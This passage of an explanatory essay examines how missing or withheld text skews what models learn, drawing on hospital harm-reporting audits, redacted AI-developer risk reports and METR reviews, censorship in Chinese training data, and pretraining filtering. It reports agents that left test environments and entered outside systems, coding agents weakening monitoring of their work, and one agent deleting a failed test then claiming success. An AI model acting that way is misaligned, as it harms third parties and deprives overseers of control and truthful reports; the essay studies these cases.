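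The auditors then asked the hospitals whether staff had entered each event in an incident reporting system. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had entered 40 of them, or 14% (95% confidence interval, 10% to 18%).

The capture rate varied greatly with the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Events found in charts | Events reported | Share of all harm found | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
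| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 | 2% | 13% |
| Delirium or other mental change from medication | 29 | 7 | 10% | 18% |
| Milder pressure sores | 19 | 5 | 6% | 13% |
| Low blood sugar from medication | 17 | 2 | 6% | 5% |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 | 8% | 0% |

A model that learned only from the 40 reports would overestimate the share of falls about sevenfold and would never encounter a case of fluid overload. The counts for individual types are small, so five out of five doesn't prove that hospitals report every fall. But the gap between 0 out of 24 and 5 out of 5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

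Severity made surprisingly little difference to reporting. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. Unlike in the invented company, where spectacular collapses always reached the corpus, even a death in these hospitals often did not lead to an incident report. Whether staff can see the harm happen seems to matter more. Administrators pointed out that a fall happens in a moment, while a blood clot develops over time and is harder to detect. Falls are also a common focus of hospital safety campaigns.

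Most of the missing reports seem to have causes other than concealment. Administrators thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually do report. For these, administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or believed a colleague would file the report. The administrators were guessing at other people's reasons around two years after the events. If they were right, most of the missing reports fall outside the definition of deliberate omission, but their absence distorts the collection of reports just as much.

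The 14% figure could be too high or too low. Physicians reading a chart cannot find harm that nobody recorded, so the true reporting rate may be lower. HHS OIG also warns that hospitals may not have disclosed every report they held, partly because they worried about confidentiality and legal liability. In that case the true rate is higher, because the auditors counted some harm as unreported when hospitals did have reports of it.

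In 2025, HHS OIG published a successor report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, which examined 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients whose stays ended in October 2018. Hospitals provided information on 266 of these events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 (35%) and missed 49%, while the auditors could not determine whether the remaining 16% had been captured. By the bounding method described earlier, the capture rate for these 266 events was therefore between 35% and 51%. Again, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

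The rise from 14% may partly reflect a wider definition of capture. In 2012 the auditors counted events in incident reporting systems, and in 2025 they also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% by monitoring patients in real time. Staff may also have started reporting events more often, but these figures don't show it.

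Hospitals also disagreed with the auditors about what counts as harm. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and in another 20% they could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease. They identified only 8% of the missed events as ones their systems should have captured. The audit therefore measures this disagreement as well as failures to record harm.

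Hospitals reported few of the captured events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) checked the events against the rules of the states and of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events, but they reported only 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. Only 12 of the original 266 events, or 4.5%, are therefore known to have reached an outside body. One patient died after a five-day delay in surgery for dying intestinal tissue, and hospital staff could not confirm whether anyone had told the state.

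TechTarget reports that hospitals told patients about only around a third of the harm events. Patients can put an error on the public record by complaining, suing or posting online, but not if they believe their illness simply got worse.

### Error reviews that stay confidential by law

When a hospital does investigate an error, American law may keep the result private. Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 to encourage hospitals to report errors to patient safety organizations, which collect and analyse reports from many providers. The act protects the reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for such an organization and sends to it, the organization's own analyses, and the deliberations involved. With few exceptions, lawyers cannot subpoena this material, journalists cannot obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, and courts cannot admit it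 as evidence.

A court can order a hospital to produce a patient's medical record, but the hospital's analysis of an error is confidential if the hospital prepared it for a patient safety organization and sent it there. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds. The chart shows the dose and the bleeding. The analysis may explain that two vials had nearly identical labels and stood on the same shelf. Someone who later reads only the chart would not learn why the nurse gave the wrong dose.

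The law lets some information out. Hospitals and patient safety organizations may release material that identifies nobody, and a document that identifies providers can be released if all of them agree. A judge can also allow a document to be used in a criminal trial. The department must publish national statistics based on anonymous reports. A model trained on public text could therefore learn about broad trends in medical errors but see few detailed explanations of individual errors. Hospitals' own files often lack these explanations too. Of the 19 complete incident reports that HHS OIG examined for the 2012 audit, only 10 contained information about factors that contributed to the event.

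HHS, the health department, says that keeping reviews confidential lets hospitals examine errors without fearing greater liability. If that is right, many of these reviews would not exist without confidentiality, so not every one is a loss to the public corpus. Confidentiality also limits what auditors can count. In 2025, HHS OIG left reports to patient safety organizations out of its figures because the law protects them, so hospitals may have reported more than 12 of the 266 events to someone outside.

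### Which medical text reaches a model

Hospital archives are mostly private, and hospitals usually restrict access even to records with patients' names removed. MIMIC, a well-known research database with records from the same Boston hospital that Rahimian and colleagues studied, is open only to researchers who complete a training course and sign an agreement. General-purpose models therefore learn medicine largely from textbooks, research papers, published case reports and health websites.

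Such a model is affected less by what clinicians choose to write in their notes than by which cases authors and editors choose to publish. Doctors tend to publish a case because it was rare or taught them something. A journal has more reason to print the case of a student whose apparent psychosis turned out to be brain inflammation than that of a student with an ordinary first episode. A model that took published cases as typical would overestimate how often inflammation is the cause.

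Textbooks and population studies can correct that impression, since they often state how common a disease is. But they can't easily provide information about the suspicions that psychiatrists quietly dropped, so a general model would still have little basis for estimating how often a suspicion of psychosis turns out to be wrong. A model can also learn from the public HHS OIG audits that hospitals miss much of the harm they cause, but the individual cases are harder to learn about because few of the underlying incident reports are public.

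Clinicians' omissions matter more when a hospital or company trains a model on clinical notes. The model then learns from what clinicians were willing to write down, though it can also use some gaps as clues, such as laboratory tests that doctors never ordered. Research on patient access and incident reporting measures what clinicians said, wrote and reported, but not how their omissions change a model's probabilities, so that effect remains an inference.

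A more direct test could use records from the German clinics described earlier, where staff keep an internal entry and a reworded version for patients. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the internal entries and another on the patients' versions, then ask both how likely psychosis is in the same new patients. Because the two versions also differ in wording, a third copy would need to be trained on the patients' versions with only the missing suspicions restored. If the third copy's answers matched the first's, the omissions would explain the difference between the first two copies. The test would still miss any suspicion that staff left out of both versions.

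Models may also start to influence the notes. Meier-Diedrich and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians may already be using generative AI to help write notes that patients will read. A tool trained on notes from which clinicians have removed their suspicions may learn to leave suspicions out. A clinician who would have recorded a worry could then sign a draft that doesn't mention it, and that note could become training text for the next model.

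## What AI developers keep confidential about safety failures

Auditors could measure what hospital reporting systems missed because they could also read the patients' charts. A few outsiders have made a similar comparison at AI companies. METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has read both the confidential and published versions of safety documents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Where the confidential version changed METR's judgment on a point, someone who reads only the public version is likely to misjudge that point, and a language model trained on public text may too. These comparisons cover only the difference between what a company knows and what it publishes, not what any model believes.

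### Two versions of one risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend (misalignment) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automatic filter. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with publishing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet, on the assumption that it didn't leave out the worst ones.

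Three METR reviewers could partly check that assumption because they had the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

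A reader of the public version could therefore be right about the models of July 2026 and still be wrong about later ones. Good monitoring might also contain a more capable model, but a limit on ability disappears once someone builds a model without it. The review was light, and the reviewers relied only on the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The examples are still unpublished, so the public knows in which direction the August report misled readers about monitoring, but not by how much.

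The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Developers watch this figure because AI that improves AI could advance faster than their safety work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

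The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but it is equally consistent with factors of 1.2 and 1.97. A model that had learned only this sentence could reasonably spread its probability across the whole range, while Anthropic's staff would have put most of theirs near the top. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

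### A conclusion without its evidence

On 5 November 2026, METR published a longer study of the same question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

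Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence behind them. In the report, Anthropic says it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what is missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the missing evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

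The evidence that METR could publish supports a weaker conclusion. METR's main public measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers who want more certainty have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

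Some of the difference comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of internal models rule that out. A company that doesn't release its strongest models also keeps back the most recent data on the pace of progress.

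### When nobody reports anything

An earlier METR review shows how easily missing information can be treated as evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of METR's own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

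As explained earlier, this absence of reports is stronger evidence the more likely it is that someone would have spoken up. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and a customer who automated a whole field of research with it would have had every reason to publicize it. The argument would be much weaker for an internal model, since only the developer's staff would know what it had done.

Readers sometimes can't tell that a company withheld information or withdrew from a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. Participants could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so a fifth company could have joined and left without the public knowing. Participants could also redact information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to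 its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its findings, but each of these practices is more likely to remove unfavorable information than favorable information.

METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, and the material it removed from the published version didn't affect its conclusions. In a forum discussion, Sato listed that material: details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report.

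Most of these comparisons concern Anthropic, largely because it let outsiders read its files and report what they found. A developer that gives outsiders no such access might withhold more, but its omissions never become public. If readers, or a model trained on such reports, judged companies by their known omissions, they could rate the most secretive company as the most trustworthy.

### Counting incidents

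Developers also disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents left test environments and got into other people's systems. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's president discussed the incident in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how Anthropic found four incidents of its own. Its staff searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, an outside organization, to read, they came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The fourth incident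 was missing from the public record for seven months because Anthropic had overlooked it, not because anyone had decided to hide it.

The published counts give very different impressions of how often AI systems misbehave. The table adds two from outside the companies. One is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also examines that test. The other is from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which used a language model to grade thousands of real programming sessions for several behaviours, including an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission.

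| Who counted | Where they looked | What they found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | About 141,000 transcripts of security tests | 3 incidents of access to outside systems | 1 per 47,000 |
| Anthropic, September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 such incidents | 1 per 120 million |
| AISI | 43 runs of a security test | 9 runs with unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations | About 1 in 5 |
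| Zhang | 4,990 public programming sessions | Severe cases of weakened monitoring or review | About 1 in 50 |

These rates measure different things. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that protect public users. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where an agent had little chance of reaching an outside system. A model that learned the rates but not these circumstances could justify almost any estimate.

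A company also chooses how to describe an incident. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critic recalls a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its four incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". In each, a configuration error had put the models online, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. Someone who read only the letter would think the incidents were network faults and expect better network settings to prevent another.

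Leaks reveal some of what developers keep confidential. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. The report did not include the number of tests or incidents.

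### Who receives the reports

New laws require developers to report some incidents, mostly to officials. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of them in anonymized, combined form.

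SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in during a security test would probably not qualify if nobody was injured. The law's rules on redaction are more useful. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and if they redact a passage, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

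The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. The Act requires officials to protect confidential information. Developers who follow the code publish summaries of their safety documents when needed to assess or reduce risks, but they can remove sensitive commercial details. The code does not require them to publish each incident report.

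Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, though not necessarily to publish them, and The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines.

All three arrangements could therefore work as intended and still add little to the text models learn from. California's yearly summary is the most promising, because a published total, even without names, can be used to correct a selective record, at least for the few incidents the law covers.

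### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. If AI has doubled the pace of progress at one company, a detailed account of how could help rivals speed up too, which would worry anyone who thinks the pace is dangerous. A description of how an agent got into someone else's system could help an attacker do the same. The organisations whose systems it entered may also prefer not to be named.

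Confidentiality also makes inspection easier to arrange. METR saw internal test scores, computing data and forecasts on terms that let Anthropic redact them. A company that expected everything to be published would probably have shown less. Hospitals receive legal protection for their error reviews for the same reason, as do people in aviation who report their own mistakes.

These reasons justify some omissions better than others. A rival would learn little about building a stronger model from a count of monitoring failures, although details of which failures went unnoticed might help someone evade monitoring. The figure of 1.97 became public within three months of the August report, so the risk of helping competitors is a weak explanation for the vaguer "not yet by a factor of 2".

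### What developers disclose about training text

Even if every incident became public, an outsider would still need to know whether a given model's training data included the reports. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined what developers disclose about pretraining for 41 models or groups of models from 17 families. They scored the official documents on 24 yes-or-no criteria. ChatGPT made a first pass, and both authors then checked every score.

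The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The 27 models whose developers released little beyond the trained model averaged 5.2, and the 14 whose developers also released substantial training code and data, or the means to rebuild them, averaged 16.1. A model failed a criterion when the documents gave too little information, so its developer may well have kept records that it did not publish.

Developers disclosed the amount of training text much more often than its contents. Of the 41 entries, 37 met the criterion for data size, three met the one for composition by domain, and two met the one for language mix. None met the criterion for overlap between the training text and the tests used to evaluate the model. Documentation did not reliably improve with newer models. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta named the sources of training text for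 its first Llama model and the share of each, but gave no equivalent breakdown for later versions.

A model might have no knowledge of Anthropic's January incident even though Anthropic has since published an account of it. The developer may have collected the training text before the account came out, its web crawler may have skipped the page, or someone may have filtered the page out. The account may also have been in the training data without the model learning it. These explanations call for different remedies, but an outsider who knows only that the corpus held several trillion words of web text can't tell which one is right.

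With the 14 more open models, a researcher can search the corpus for the page. But even with a complete copy, the researcher can only check for known incidents and can't find those that a company never mentioned. Islam and Zaman also covered only models that outsiders can download, which excludes the strongest commercial ones.

### What a model might believe about AI failures

Confidentiality on its own should lead a model to underestimate how often AI systems fail. News and fiction have the opposite effect. Writers were inventing machines that turn on their makers long before anyone built an AI agent, and a computer that works properly provides little plot. News outlets also cover the same event many times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz all repeated METR's figure of about two, and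 none of them included the redacted evidence.

There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, because they apply to different kinds of failure. A capable model can usually distinguish a film plot from an incident report, so fiction may have little influence on its estimates of everyday errors. Any influence it does have is probably to make rebellions and escapes seem more common. Few people write about duller failures, such as one of Zhang's examples, in which an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. A model could easily overestimate escapes and underestimate failures like this one.

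Researchers could use Zhang's data to find out by describing the public programming sessions to a model and asking what share contained a severe case of weakened monitoring or review. Zhang found such cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions. With sampling error, the range is about 1.5% to 2.3%, so an answer of 10% or 0.1% would be clearly wrong. The model's training text would have to end before August 2026, when Zhang published the result, because otherwise the model might repeat the published figure. Researchers should also ask about single sessions, showing the model only the user's request, as in the test proposed earlier for audited failure rates.

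A second set of questions should compare dramatic failures, such as break-ins during security tests, with dull ones, such as false reports of finished work. If news and fiction shape the model's beliefs, it should overestimate how often the dramatic failures happen relative to the dull ones. Questions about human programmers would show whether the model overestimates software failures in general. Later training may also teach a chatbot to play down the faults of AI systems, so researchers should ask the same questions of the model as it was immediately after pretraining.

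The measured rates are imperfect targets. Zhang designed the grading to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it may have missed some real ones. The severe rates were only 0.0% and 0.1% in programming sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so any question about the rates has to specify whose sessions it covers.

Delayed disclosures offer a more direct test of how withholding information affects models. Between August and early November 2026, the public could read Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" but not METR's account of the private estimate. Researchers could compare models trained only on text from before 5 November with models also trained on later text, asking each how likely it is that the factor in the private report was above 1.8. If the earlier models spread their probability over a wide range of factors and the later ones concentrated it near two, the missing figure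 had affected what the earlier models believed. The later models would also differ in other ways, so researchers would need control questions about facts that nobody had withheld. One figure proves little, but researchers could repeat the test for every incident that a company discloses late.

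## What happens when text is censored or withheld from training

A company can keep its own incidents private, but a government that censors the web can remove a subject from millions of pages. If a similar body of uncensored text exists, researchers can train one model on each and compare what the two have learned. This is not a true experiment, because censorship is not assigned at random. But it lets researchers trace omissions from the text into the model, while hospital audits and incident reports can only identify omissions in the text.

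### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked since May 2015, with Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the Chinese company Baidu. Every edit to Baidu Baike is reviewed before publication, editors must register their real names, and pages on national leaders and other sensitive subjects may cite only government media. The site had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, so it is attractive to anyone who needs a lot of Chinese text.

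Chinese Wikipedia had pages on the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests) and the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi, but Baidu Baike had none. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages on the June Fourth Movement and Wu'erkaixi, the site automatically returned an error. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other missing pages are due to censorship.

The study predates today's chatbots and uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers (300 per word here) calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Another team had already used the same algorithm to make one set of embeddings from each encyclopedia. Yang and Roberts took groups of words for concepts such as elections and calculated each group's similarity to a set of positive words minus its similarity to a set of negative words. They used two pairs of these sets. One pair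 came from Communist Party propaganda, which associates China with stability and prosperity and Western democracy with chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words.

With the propaganda words, Baidu's embeddings placed freedom, democracy and collective action 0.50 to 0.66 standard deviations closer to chaos and decline than Wikipedia's did, and the Communist Party 1.05 standard deviations closer to stability and prosperity. With the general dictionary, democracy still looked worse in Baidu's embeddings, but freedom and collective action showed no clear difference.

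Yang and Roberts then trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. The best type of program got 82.8% of headlines right with Baidu's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed how the errors differed. With Baidu's embeddings, the programs tended to rate headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and a program with Wikipedia's embeddings labelled it positive, while the same program with Baidu's embeddings labelled it negative.

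The result for dissidents is the most informative about missing text. Yang and Roberts expected dissidents to look worse in Baidu's embeddings than in Wikipedia's, but by the general dictionary they looked better, probably because Baidu Baike barely mentions them. Twelve of the 18 people in this group had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia, even though it is much smaller. Hostile articles would have pulled their names towards negative words, but with so little text the names' positions were probably close to arbitrary. The method also requires a word to appear in both sets of embeddings, so it can't measure a name that censors have removed completely.

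Yang and Roberts could not isolate the effect of censorship. Baidu Baike and Wikipedia have different editors, and censorship itself influences who volunteers to edit and what those people know. Baidu Baike also contains approved text that Wikipedia lacks, so some of the difference may come from what the state added.

### State media in language models

Yang and Roberts later joined a larger study of modern models, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The team collected about 730,000 news items that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched for their wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with these items, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned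 political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would still leave most of the copied wording.

The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models' output. They gave several models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

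To test cause and effect, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news matched by topic and date, and a third on random Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect. After 64,000 documents, answers from the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy, not an autocracy, while answers from the version trained on random web text still described it as autocratic.

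Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read each pair of answers in a single language, without labels, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. Questions from real users produced the same pattern, but another language model judged those answers.

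The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers about its government tended to be in its own language, compared with English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues report on a companion website that they repeated three of the six studies with newer models, and the main results held. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases.

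However, none of these studies removed any text. The pretraining experiment added approved articles, while a censor also deletes critical ones. For a model that only tracks proportions, adding and deleting can be equivalent. A corpus with 100 favourable and 100 critical articles reaches a ratio of two to one if the state adds 100 favourable articles or deletes 50 critical ones. But after the addition, all 100 critical articles are still there, with their names, dates and events, whereas deletion can remove the only account of an event. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that deletion changes a model's tone, but it doesn't measure how many facts a model loses. The comparisons between languages can't separate the effects of addition and deletion, because the Chinese web reflects both.

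### A model that doesn't know and a model that won't say

A chatbot may also fail to answer because its developer has restricted it. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time. The five foreign models refused at most 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4o never did.

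Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign developers' models was much larger. If gaps in Chinese text caused these refusals, the language of the question should matter more than who built the model. The Chinese models also refused less often on less sensitive political topics. Pan and Xu think that Chinese rules requiring companies to restrict political content may be an important cause, though their comparison can't prove it.

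A gap in training text is more likely to produce a wrong answer than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. It is unclear from the answer alone whether the model never learned who Liu was or later training steered it away from the truth. With a refusal, the user can at least see that something is missing, and *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), a study of where states control the internet, describes censorship through training data as more insidious.

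### Removing one subject on purpose

Developers can deliberately remove a subject from the training data and measure the result. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) from scratch. They trained one model on the whole corpus and others on versions without text related to biological weapons. They used the same amount of text for each model, so the main difference was the missing subject.

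The filter used a list of technical terms from 24,453 research papers on the subject. The strict version dropped every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the total. A less strict version passed those documents to a second program, which kept the ones it classified as harmless. At its most permissive setting, that program dropped only 0.94%, so the strict filter probably discarded a good deal of ordinary science.

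| Test | Full corpus | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, four answers shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Removed subject, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge across many school and university subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first three tests, but a model that sees all the answers together can eliminate some by their style. In the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, but some clues probably remained. When it had to score each answer separately, the strictly filtered model did no better than chance, though its general knowledge was almost intact.

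A score at chance level doesn't show whether a model is ignorant or confidently wrong. One model might give each of four answers a probability of 25%. Another might give 97% to an answer picked at random and 1% to each of the others. Both would be right a quarter of the time, but the average log-loss, the penalty introduced earlier, would be 1.39 for the first model and 3.46 for the second. O'Brien and colleagues reported accuracy but not confidence. They have released the models, so other researchers could measure confidence.

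The filter dropped documents by subject, removing correct and incorrect statements alike, so there is some reason to expect the model to be ignorant of the subject rather than mistaken about it. By contrast, a company that publishes its successes and hides its failures leaves plenty of text supporting the wrong conclusion.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to mislead models by adding documents with false biology to their training. This failed, and the models' scores on the removed subject often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough biological vocabulary to exploit clues in the test. They also generated each document separately, without a common plan, which probably kept the models from forming a coherent false belief. A newspaper or ministry that repeats one agreed story would not have this problem.

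The filtered models still performed well on questions about the removed subject when given a passage that contained the answer. By the same logic, a hospital model that was never trained on a clinician's suspicions could still take one into account if the clinician typed it into the prompt.

Further training also helps to distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used a method called circuit breaking to scramble how models processed the subject after they had learned it. A little more training on ordinary Wikipedia text brought the knowledge back. The same training did not teach the subject to the filtered models, which also resisted learning it during 10,000 steps of training on text about it. Researchers could try this on an open Chinese model that gets Liu Xiaobo's biography wrong. If training on unrelated text restored the correct biography, the model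 must have learned it earlier. If it didn't, a gap in the training data would become more likely, although some forms of suppression might also survive the training.

Filtering knowledge out of training text can be more effective for larger models than for smaller ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found this when they removed medical knowledge from the training text of models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes. For the largest models, filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual words and word pieces did less damage to other knowledge than dropping whole documents.

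Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

### Working out a fact from hints

A filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave documents that imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints. They further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between well-known cities and "City 50337", a made-up name for Paris. These documents never mentioned Paris or any city within 2,000 kilometres of it. They then asked the model which city "City 50337" was, without including any of the distances in the prompt or letting the model reason in writing.

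Across five hidden cities, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also combine the answer with what it already knew. When asked which food was common in the hidden city, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives. All five cities were famous, which probably made them easier to guess from a rough location.

Another task resembles the company that hides its failures more closely, because the model had to learn a rate from individual cases. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on single flips of biased coins, then asked how likely each coin was to land heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single document could reveal the answer. The models often stated the wrong probability, but those trained on an 80% coin consistently assigned a higher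 probability to the answer "80%" than those trained on a 70% coin did. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

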